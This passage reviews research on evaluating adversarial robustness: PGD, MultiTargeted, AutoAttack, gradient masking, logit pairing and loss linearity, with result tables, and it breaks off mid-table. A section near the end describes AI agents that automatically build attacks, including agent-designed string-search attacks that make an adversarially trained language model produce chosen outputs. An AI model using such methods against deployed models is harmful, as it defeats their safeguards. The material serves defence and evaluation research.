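Gowal and colleagues propose MultiTargeted, which runs a separate attack for each wrong class t and maximizes z_t − z_y. In the example, two runs always succeed. In a linear classifier, each of these differences is a linear function of the input, so it has no separate peaks. The extra peak comes only from taking the highest score among several wrong classes. Gowal and colleagues prove that for any linear classifier and a box of allowed inputs, one run per wrong class finds the exact worst case.

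They also attacked a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Ordinary PGD with two restarts fooled 96.16% of those that could be fooled. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but the rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. A more robust model tends to leave fewer wrong classes within reach, so adversarial training can make such stalling more common.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Gowal and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are nearly linear within the box. They compared MultiTargeted with PGD at equal computation, using the PGD settings that worked best on each network. All the networks were adversarially trained, so the gains weren't measured on other kinds of defence. One network was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions within the box.

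| Network | PGD | MultiTargeted | Gradient computations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.51% | 44.05% | 180,000 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% | 180,000 |
| MNIST (Mądry and colleagues) | 88.21% | 88.43% | 1,800,000 |

On the CIFAR-10 networks, adding restarts to PGD soon stopped helping, and MultiTargeted with a single run per class beat PGD with hundreds of restarts. The MNIST network was much less linear, and PGD gained more on it from many random starts than MultiTargeted did from targeting each class.

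MultiTargeted can also change how two models compare. Xie and colleagues' denoising network for ImageNet did clearly better than their plain one when each attack aimed at a randomly chosen class. It also did better under ordinary untargeted PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

### Rare starting points

An attack can fool some images only from a small fraction of starting points. If each random start succeeds with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5% with five starts and 63% with 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 starts. A few restarts can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged even when many of the remaining images are vulnerable.

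This may explain why the pre-trained CIFAR-10 model in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* had 57.2% accuracy under a single run of 100 steps but only 52.9% under 1,000 restarts. Croce and Hein tested the same model on all 10,000 test images and measured 57.1% under PGD with five restarts and 54.9% under their full set of attacks. The test with 1,000 restarts covered only 1,000 images, so the two-point difference between its result and theirs could be due to chance. A varied set of attacks may therefore find most of the adversarial examples that 1,000 restarts find, with a small fraction of the computation.

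Attacks can also need fewer restarts if they choose better starting points. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) reviews several methods for doing this. One of them, output-diversified initialization, is based on the finding that random changes to the pixels often give nearly identical class scores, so repeated runs end in similar places. This method uses the first few steps to push the scores in a random direction before the main attack begins. Adaptive Auto Attack (2022) instead chooses the direction using perturbations that have already fooled the model on other images.

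### The four attacks in AutoAttack

No single remedy works on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, again with 100 steps for each of nine classes.
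- Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients and may query the model 5,000 times.

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so a researcher can't weaken the test by choosing them badly. On 48 of 49 models, it gave a lower accuracy than the models' designers had published. On the other model, it came within 0.03 points of the published figure, although the designers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

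The size of the reduction depended on the type of defence. Ten of the CIFAR-10 networks used standard adversarial training or a close variant, such as a faster version, TRADES, extra data or pre-training. Their published accuracies fell by 0.3 to 4.7 points, averaging 3.1. None of the ten was among the thirteen models that lost more than 10 points. Wang and Zhang's best network fell from a published accuracy of 66.9% to 26.9%.

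These reductions depend partly on how weak the designers' own attacks were. Croce and Hein's tests of individual attacks give a better comparison. The first three columns of results below use five restarts of 100 steps, and the PGD column gives the best of the six versions they tried.

| CIFAR-10 network | PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
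| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.6% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| Carmon model | 61.8% | 61.5% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Pre-trained model | 57.1% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| TRADES | 55.2% | 55.1% | 54.0% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Feature scattering | 57.3% | 62.0% | 49.0% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Wang and Zhang | 61.0% | 67.8% | 36.6% | 29.7% | 26.9% |

On the first four networks, the adaptive step size lowers accuracy by at most about 0.3 points more than PGD does. Targeting each wrong class accounts for most of the rest of AutoAttack's advantage, and its other parts add almost nothing. Over the ten adversarially trained networks, accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.8 to 4.6 points lower than under the best PGD attack. PGD had therefore stalled on vulnerable images that make up only a few per cent of the test set.

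The results differ on MNIST, where Square Attack left Mądry and colleagues' network with 88.56% accuracy and the two forms of Auto-PGD left it with 90.57%. Square Attack's random search therefore found about 200 images that single runs of Auto-PGD had missed.

### Years of attacks on the same networks

Two public challenges show how much better attacks have achieved against fixed targets. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, released an adversarially trained network and kept a leaderboard of attacks on it until May 2022. The weights stayed the same throughout, so any fall in accuracy came from the attacks. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. These are some of the entries:

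| Attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Score gap to the best-chosen wrong class | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| Interval Attacks | February 2019 | 88.42% |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with output-diversified initialization | February 2020 | 88.13% |
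| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Fifty restarts lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on the first day. New attacks over nearly four years lowered it by another 1.6 points, and more than two-thirds of that drop had come by February 2019.

Brute force did almost as well as the new methods. Gowal and colleagues tuned ordinary PGD and ran it with 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps each, and it reached 88.21%, 21 images short of the 2021 record. The new attacks' main advantage on this network was needing less computation.

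The group released a similar network through the *cifar10 challenge* (2017). Its accuracy was 45.21% under 20-step PGD with ten restarts. In 2019, FAB lowered it to 44.51% and MultiTargeted to 44.03%. In 2020, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44.04% on what is probably the same network, and RobustBench still listed that figure in April 2026.

Both scores fell by one to two points and then levelled off again. This counts against the idea that ordinary PGD misses most of the vulnerable images on such networks. It is weaker evidence that the final scores are the exact worst case, because later attackers may have lost interest or used methods that miss the same images.

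### Mixing attack objectives

Newer attacks combine objectives within a single run. Antoniou and colleagues switched between cross-entropy, the score gap and DLR during 100 steps of PGD. They suggest that changing the objective lets the attack visit more distant points. Their method beat PGD with any single objective on all 25 robust models they tried. They report that combining cross-entropy with the score gap lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by a further 1.39.

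Al-Najjar and Jelasity made a similar change to Auto-PGD. Their simplest version uses cross-entropy for the gradient it computes before the main loop and DLR for everything after that. Reversing the order made the attack weaker. Their best version also begins by pushing the image away from the class with the tenth-highest score, until the identity of that class settles down. The table shows its results on four large adversarially trained networks, where Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet:

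| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Hybrid | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.48% | 71.61% | 70.74% | 70.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 42.88% | 42.70% |
| House numbers | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

The hybrid attack comes within 0.7 points of the targeted one and takes a seventh to a fifth of the time. Running both and keeping the worse result for each image lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points compared with the targeted attack alone. Accuracy again levels off once the attack can target the right class, though 3 to 6 points below the cross-entropy figure.

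Doldo and colleagues also appear to have tested the CIFAR-100 model in this table. They left DLR out of their comparison because they had seen only marginal differences between it and cross-entropy. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's figures for the two objectives differ by 4.2 points, which casts further doubt on the claim that plain PGD can match stronger attacks.

### What the current leaderboard shows

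RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also lists the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved. In April 2026 its top CIFAR-10 model, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, had 73.71% accuracy on both measures.

Most entries have the same figure in both columns, which may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack. Eleven adversarially trained models are more informative because their designers tested them with both AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. Adding MultiTargeted lowered their accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.13 points.

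AutoAttack is less reliable on models that add unusual components to an adversarially trained network. One such model uses MeanSparse, which removes some of the variation in the network's internal features. Its accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but only 73.10% under Auto-PGD with approximate gradients for the added component. Another model adds a component based on differential equations. Its accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack alone to 64.20% when AutoAttack was combined with adversarial images made for the ordinary network underneath.

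## The view that apparent robustness is often gradient masking

Gradient masking is another possible explanation for a plateau in attack success. If the gradients don't lead to adversarial images, PGD may do no better with a thousand steps than with ten. Sceptics conclude that a defence may survive an attack only by disabling it, without removing the model's weakness.

The main evidence for this view is the record of published defences. In their 2019 guide to evaluation, Carlini and colleagues wrote that few had withstood attacks tailored to them and that most papers proposing one soon turned out to be wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, while a defender would have to show that no attack can succeed.

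### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" to mean masking that a defence's design necessarily causes, as opposed to masking that a network learns during training. They describe three kinds of obfuscated gradients and a way to attack each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative. Ten-level thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, where each digit records whether the value exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes no digit, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this by running the defence unchanged when computing the model's output, but replacing the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need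 more steps, but it still finds adversarial images.

Numerical rounding can also mask gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained on voting data. These networks were often so confident that the probability of one class rounded to exactly 1. A modified form of the DLR objective solved the problem.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network. Each gradient reflects only one random draw, and the next may point in a different direction, but the attacker can average the gradients over many draws. One such defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had dismissed an attack over more of the random patterns as "computationally impossible".

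Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a loop, for example to clean up an image before classifying it. The gradient has to pass back through every round and may shrink towards zero or become extremely large. An attacker can avoid passing gradients through the loop by searching only among images that the clean-up would leave unchanged.

### Which defences fell in 2018

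Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy the designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
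| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans up the image first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues concluded that two defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. One was the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy at 47% and could not lower it below what had been claimed. Gradient attacks fooled the network on some images, and Mądry and colleagues had already run the usual checks for gradient masking. The other defence added adversarial images generated with an earlier network to its training data. It was much weaker, with 15% accuracy at about half the perturbation budget, but its designers had claimed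 little more than that.

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%. The encoding's designers had trained the combined model with a 7-step attack that handled the encoding badly, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one. In their own tests, images made to fool a different network reduced the model's accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full access to the model reduced it only to 80%. This was a warning sign that the direct attack was weak.

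Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each needed to converge. They consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps. A defence that only slows an attack from one second to ten has not made the model more robust.

### Weak attacks and gradient-free search

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains why masking is so common. Researchers develop defences against whatever attack they have, and a change that makes adversarial images harder for that attack to find improves the score just as much as one that removes them.

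They call the resulting error a model's obscurity to an attack. Measured in accuracy, it is

obscurity = robust accuracy under the attack − exact worst-case accuracy

A model's obscurity to an attack is the gap between its accuracy under that attack and its accuracy under the strongest possible attack. Testing the model with a stronger attack gives a lower bound on this gap. Uesato and colleagues found that PixelDefend was 75% accurate on FGSM images made against the undefended network, but at most 10% accurate under their own attack, so its obscurity to the first attack was at least 65 percentage points.

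Their own attack uses SPSA, a search method that needs no gradients. At each step it draws a random list v of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and evaluates the attack objective f at two nearby images. The estimated gradient is

g = v · [ f(x + δv) − f(x − δv) ] / 2δ

The method averages this estimate over many random lists and then takes an ordinary step. Because it compares images a distance δ apart, it can work where a derivative is zero or doesn't exist, but it is orders of magnitude less efficient than using gradients.

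Ordinary PGD was enough to break some defences. The winner of a 2017 competition placed a denoising network in front of the classifier, and its designers had tested it only with images made to fool the classifier without the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the two networks together, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75% to 0%.

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to check whether an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had learned to mask its gradients. Accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD. They call this "far from conclusive", though it fits the view that PGD is close to the best possible attack on such networks. The check can only reveal adversarial examples that SPSA can find, and SPSA was the weaker attack on this network.

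### Adversarial logit pairing

The clearest case in which more steps kept helping is a defence by two of the researchers who developed the early gradient attacks. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted adversarial training to work on ImageNet. They added a penalty for any difference between the class scores (the logits) of a clean image x and its attacked version x′:

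training loss = classification loss + λ · average of D( z(x), z(x′) )

Here z is the list of class scores, D measures the distance between two lists, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty was meant to train the network to give the two images similar scores, as well as the same label.

Against attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class with a budget of 16, the paper's version of adversarial training was reported to be 3.9% accurate on ImageNet, and logit pairing raised this to 27.9%. These were the worst results from a set of eight attacks, but no attack took more than 10 steps, and no step was larger than 2. An attack could therefore change a pixel's value by at most 20, within an allowed range 32 wide. From a random start, about three pixels in eight would be too far from a given edge of that range to reach it.

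Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. With the released evaluation code, raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps, which lowered accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. In the untargeted setting, where any wrong class counts as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

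An undefended network's accuracy was also close to 0% at this budget, so logit pairing had slowed the attack without stopping it. In plots of the loss around individual images, the logit-pairing model's surface was sometimes bumpier, and the loss was lower close to the image, so PGD needed more steps to succeed.

The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different models. Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result but replied that their published figures came from models they had not released. Their paper describes an Inception network, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. The new result therefore shows that the released model is not robust and casts doubt on the original figure, but it doesn't measure how far off that figure was.

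Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured the effect while holding the model fixed. They also tested two methods from Kannan and colleagues' paper that need less computation because they use no attacked images in training. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the scores of two random clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large scores. The short attack in the table takes 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. The long attack takes 200 steps on MNIST and 400 on the others, with larger steps, and the last column adds 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on the others.

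| Dataset and training | Short attack | Long attack | Long attack with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
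| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |

Under the short attack, the released logit-pairing model looks better than adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, and logit squeezing looks better on CIFAR-10. The strongest attack reverses both rankings. The adversarially trained networks also lose 7 to 9 points of accuracy, but part of that drop is due to the short attack's limited reach.

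Mosbach and colleagues attribute the large drops to a loss surface with many local maxima. They ran PGD 10,000 times on single MNIST images and recorded the final loss of each run. On some images, only a few runs exceeded 2.30, the loss above which a wrong answer is certain. Someone who ran PGD only once would nearly always have counted such an image as robust. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, had found that final losses on adversarially trained networks fell within a narrow band.

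Gradient-free search only partly exposed the weakness of the MNIST network with logit squeezing. The network kept 54.1% accuracy under SPSA, even after more than 1.6 million evaluations per image, but only 5.0% under PGD with restarts. SPSA still moves uphill from one starting point, so a loss surface with many peaks can trap it too. Uesato and colleagues' SPSA check therefore gives less reassurance about adversarial training.

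Logit pairing may still improve robustness slightly. On CIFAR-10, two of the networks trained with adversarial logit pairing kept between 10% and 11% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with about 7% for adversarial training alone. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this gain came from real robustness or from more distortion of the loss.

### Attacks designed for one defence

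By 2020, designers tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined thirteen such defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Its attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used only well-known tools, so the paper attributes the overestimated robustness to the way researchers evaluate defences rather than to a lack of technique.

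One defence masked gradients on purpose by keeping only the k largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero, so that small changes to the image made the model's predictions change abruptly. In other cases the attack had the wrong objective, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could have missed images that fool the model, and extra steps can't fix that.

The paper also found that combining adversarial training with many defences made models less robust than adversarial training alone, as had happened with thermometer encoding. The cause was again a weak attack during training. If that attack can't reliably find adversarial images, the model doesn't learn to resist them.

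### Attacks by AI agents

The 2020 paper concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving AI agents a defence's code and asking them to write a program that attacked it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A defence counts as broken if the attack reduces its accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy.

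The best agent on the research code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 implementations. In the final version of Carlini and colleagues' paper, from July 2025, a group of agents together broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the simplified ones.

The agents had less success against adversarially trained models. The lowest accuracy any agent in the first version reached was 57% on TRADES, 61% on the pre-trained CIFAR-10 model, and 61% to 62% on two other variants of adversarial training. By contrast, the agents reduced accuracy to 2% on the defence that keeps the k largest values and to 0.1% on the MagNet defence.

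The count of broken defences exaggerates this difference. TRADES had a clean accuracy of 85%, so an agent would have had to push its accuracy below 43% to break it, and even AutoAttack had left a TRADES network at 53.1%. The accuracies are better evidence. The agents left TRADES and the pre-trained model with accuracies 4 to 6 points higher than AutoAttack did, so they found most of the known failures and no large new group.

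A defence that survives this benchmark is not necessarily robust. The agents produced no working attack on the logit-pairing model, which researchers had broken in 2018, or on any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. The Claude 3.7 agent never found a fix when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction.

Agents have since become good enough to improve the attack methods themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started from more than 30 published algorithms for attacking language models, then wrote and tested new ones. These attacks search for a short string of text that makes the model produce a chosen output. The agents developed their methods on smaller, unrelated models, using random strings as the target output. The best method then succeeded on all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, an adversarially trained language model, compared with 82% for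 the best earlier method.

Both methods had the same computing budget, so the gain came from a better algorithm rather than a longer attack. The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning known techniques, as the human attackers of 2020 also did. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should now, at a minimum, be tested against automated attacks of this kind. The work covers only language models, so it does not show that agents could find a similar gain on adversarially trained image classifiers.

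*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms such as PGD break the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than any human could. People mostly had to find an objective and a usable gradient for PGD.

### Whether the failures carry over to standard adversarial training

Defenders of adversarial training reply that most of these failures occurred in other methods. The broken defences typically added something that disrupts gradients, such as an encoding, a random transformation or a clean-up loop. Standard adversarial training adds none of these and leaves the network's layers unchanged.

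Logit pairing is the hardest case for this reply because it uses attacked images in training. But the released models were trained to classify only clean images, and used attacked images only in the penalty. The training attacks also aimed at a particular wrong class, whereas Mądry and colleagues' attacks raised the loss without targeting a class. Engstrom and colleagues list both differences as departures from the original method.

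Mosbach and colleagues trained several networks from scratch on Tiny ImageNet and ran the strongest attack on each. The network trained with logit pairing and only clean images in the classification loss had 0.8% accuracy. When that loss used only attacked images, accuracy was 16.5% with logit pairing and 16.3% without it. These results suggest that the robustness came from training the network to classify attacked images, and that logit pairing added almost nothing.

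Later results also undercut the original reason for logit pairing, which was that plain adversarial training barely worked on ImageNet. Later in 2018, Xie and colleagues used plain adversarial training to train a network that was still 39.2% accurate after 2,000 attack steps, with the same perturbation budget and randomly chosen target classes.

Sceptics can answer that masking would also be harder to discover in an adversarially trained network because it has no added component. Attackers broke many other defences by finding the component that spoiled the gradient and working around it, but adversarial training on one-step attacks can teach a network to mask its gradients without such a component. For networks trained with PGD, the best evidence against masking is that stronger later attacks, including gradient-free ones, have lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks only a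 little.

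## Whether the loss around an input is concave

If the loss were concave over the box of allowed perturbations, a converged attack would have found the exact worst case. Some theorems about adversarial training assume this concavity. It doesn't hold for image classifiers built from ReLU units, because their loss bends downwards only where two linear pieces meet. But adversarial training makes the loss nearly linear close to an image, which explains the success of short attacks better than concavity does.

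### What a concave loss would guarantee

If a pixel has a value of 100 and the budget is 8, the loss can be plotted as the pixel goes from 92 to 108. A concave loss forms a single hill, or one side of a hill, and a straight line between two points on the curve never passes above it. A convex loss forms a valley, or one side of a valley, and the straight line never passes below the curve. A linear loss is both concave and convex. With thousands of pixels, the same definitions apply along every straight line through the box of allowed pixel values.

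If the loss is concave, an attack cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the highest loss in the box. When another point in the box has a higher loss, the loss along the way there lies on or above the straight line between the two values, so it rises as soon as the attack moves towards that point. Therefore, if no small move raises the loss, the attack has already found the maximum. An attack that kept shortening its steps would get arbitrarily close to the worst case, and restarts would be unnecessary.

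Mądry and colleagues found that the loss dips between the end points of different runs, which is evidence against concavity. For ReLU networks, a short proof shows that the loss is not concave.

### Why a ReLU network's loss cannot be concave

A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its class scores are linear in the pixels. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write this as

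f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ

Here f is the list of class scores, and J is a table of the rates at which each score changes with each pixel. The equation is exact within a region of images that share the same pattern of active units, but J changes from one region to the next.

Cross-entropy is convex in the scores. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* proves this with a general inequality, but the second derivative shows the reason more directly. Suppose the image moves in a straight line within one region, so that the score of each class i changes at a constant rate sᵢ. If pᵢ is the probability of class i, the second derivative of the loss along the line is

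Σ pᵢsᵢ² − (Σ pᵢsᵢ)²

This is the variance of the rates, weighted by the model's probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so the loss never bends downwards inside a region.

Strong concavity is therefore impossible, because it requires the loss to bend downwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Even ordinary concavity over the whole box is possible only if the cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network is constant there. The loss would have to be both convex and concave inside each region, so the variance would have to be zero in every direction. All the scores would then rise and fall together, leaving the probabilities unchanged.

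The loss can still peak where regions meet. Raising a pixel might increase the loss until the pixel reaches 103, where a unit switches on and reverses the slope. The loss then has a peak at 103 even though it doesn't curve downwards on either side. The proof rules out exact concavity, but many small joins of this kind could still make the loss roughly concave on the scale of an attack's steps.

Networks with smooth units have no such regions. The curvature of their loss is the sum of the variance term, which is never negative, and a second term that comes from the curvature of the scores. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues that the second term is negligible, which would make these losses nearly convex too. The derivation uses a squared-error loss, and the paper offers only an expectation that cross-entropy behaves similarly, so the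 argument is weaker than the proof for ReLU networks.

### Why convexity does not make the attack easy

A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at one of the corners, but the box around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, too many to check. An attack can also climb to the wrong corner, as in Gowal and colleagues' V-shaped example.

Some problems of this kind are NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. Roth and colleagues list several examples for a linear map, such as J, with inputs limited to a box. It is NP-hard to find the input that produces the largest vector of score changes, whether size is the sum of the absolute changes or the Euclidean length. Finding the largest change in any single score is easy, because the attacker can move every pixel according to the sign of its weight for each class and then keep the best result. Gowal and colleagues'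 MultiTargeted attack solves linear classifiers exactly for much the same reason, since it handles one wrong class at a time.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that finding the best adversarial example for a neural network is also NP-hard, but that gradient attacks with several restarts do well in practice. Both can be true because NP-hardness concerns the hardest possible networks, and the problem may be much easier for trained networks.

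### When one step reaches the worst case

A two-class linear classifier has a convex loss that is very easy to attack. Let m be the true class's score minus the other class's score, so the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose the image has three pixels, and that raising each by one unit changes m by 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8, the best attack lowers the first and third pixels by 8 and raises the second by 8. This reduces m by 8 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 4.8. If m starts at 2, it falls to −2.8, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.86.

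One signed gradient step finds this corner, because the gradient of the loss is always the weights multiplied by a negative number, and so its signs are the same everywhere in the box. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, point out that the best attack can change abruptly when the model changes slightly. If a weight passes through zero, the corresponding pixel in the best attack moves from one edge of its range to the other.

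*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a constant gradient inside the box as the condition for FGSM to find the worst case, but this condition is stricter than necessary. In the example, the gradient becomes about eight times larger on the way to the corner, but one step is still enough because no pixel's gradient changes sign.

A one-step attack is reliable when the loss itself is close to linear, or when only one wrong class matters throughout the box. Gowal and colleagues' example shows that linear scores alone do not make an attack easy when there are more than two classes.

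### How closely the loss follows its gradient

Qin and colleagues measured the largest error that the gradient's straight-line prediction makes anywhere in the box:

γ(ε, x) = max over |δ| ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

The term δ·∇L(x) is the change in loss that the gradient at the clean image predicts. If γ is zero, the loss is exactly linear. Adding the prediction and its largest possible error gives a bound on how much any allowed change δ can alter the loss:

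| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·∇L(x) | + γ(ε, x)

The definition of γ also implies that an attack with more steps can raise the loss at most 2γ above what FGSM reaches. FGSM chooses the δ with the highest predicted loss. The true loss there is at most γ below that prediction, and the loss anywhere else in the box is at most γ above it.

They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and a budget of 8. The table shows each network's accuracy, along with the approximate size of γ on the training images.

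| Attack steps in training | Clean images | MultiTargeted attack | Typical γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.42% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 2 | 83.67% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 4 | 87.70% | 45.91% | about 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.20% | 46.03% | about 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.78% | 46.14% | about 0.1 |

The change between two and four steps was abrupt. Going from four steps to 16 added only 0.23 points of accuracy, so the benefit of a longer attack levelled off in training as well as in testing.

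When γ is 0.1, no attack can raise the loss more than 0.2 above the level FGSM reaches. Yet FGSM and PGD often give surprisingly different accuracies, with a difference of about 10 points on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Even if γ is typically 0.1 on training images, it may be much larger on some images, particularly test images. Qin and colleagues also used 50 steps of PGD to search for the maximum in γ. If that search stalled, the true value is higher, so γ isn't independent proof that attacks don't stall.

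A large γ doesn't always make the worst case hard for an attack to find. In the three-pixel example, γ is 2.16 because the cross-entropy loss steepens as the model's prediction changes, but FGSM still finds the worst case. The networks trained with one or two steps were suspicious because they combined a large γ with a jagged loss surface, which Qin and colleagues plotted for one test image.

### Training for linearity

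To test whether linearity itself helps, Qin and colleagues added it to the training objective. Their local linearity regularizer, LLR, minimizes

L(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·| δ*·∇L(x) |

where δ* is the change at which the straight-line prediction is most wrong, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. As in adversarial training, a short run of PGD looks for δ* before each weight adjustment, but it maximizes the prediction error instead of the loss.

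Penalizing γ alone should work even without the last term, because a cross-entropy loss that is steep must also curve. Qin and colleagues prove that if p is the probability of the true class and the network's scores are close enough to linear,

| δ·∇L(x) | ≤ √(2γ/p)

Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 90% and γ is 0.1. The clean loss is 0.11, the gradient term is at most 0.47, and γ adds 0.1. The worst-case loss is then at most 0.68, and an answer is certain to be right if its loss is below 0.69. This would be a guarantee only if γ were the true maximum and the scores were linear, and PGD cannot establish either.

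In their experiments, two steps of PGD were enough for the linearity penalty but not for ordinary adversarial training. With two steps, a network trained with γ as the only penalty had 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, while an adversarially trained network had 0%. With one step, the linearity penalty gave only 1.6%. The full regularizer also cut training time on ImageNet from 36 hours to 7.

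When Qin and colleagues used a stronger attack, the accuracy of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell 5.64 points, from 54.43% to 48.79%, while the accuracy of their LLR network fell 2.18 points, from 53.32% to 51.14%. They suggest that some gradient masking may occur even in standard adversarial training.

However, the attacks also had different objectives, since the weak one raised the highest score among the wrong classes and the strong one used MultiTargeted. The table separates the change in objective from the other changes, using attacks with 200 steps and 20 restarts. The last column shows the drop in accuracy from switching to MultiTargeted.

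| CIFAR-10 network | Untargeted attack | MultiTargeted attack | Points lost |
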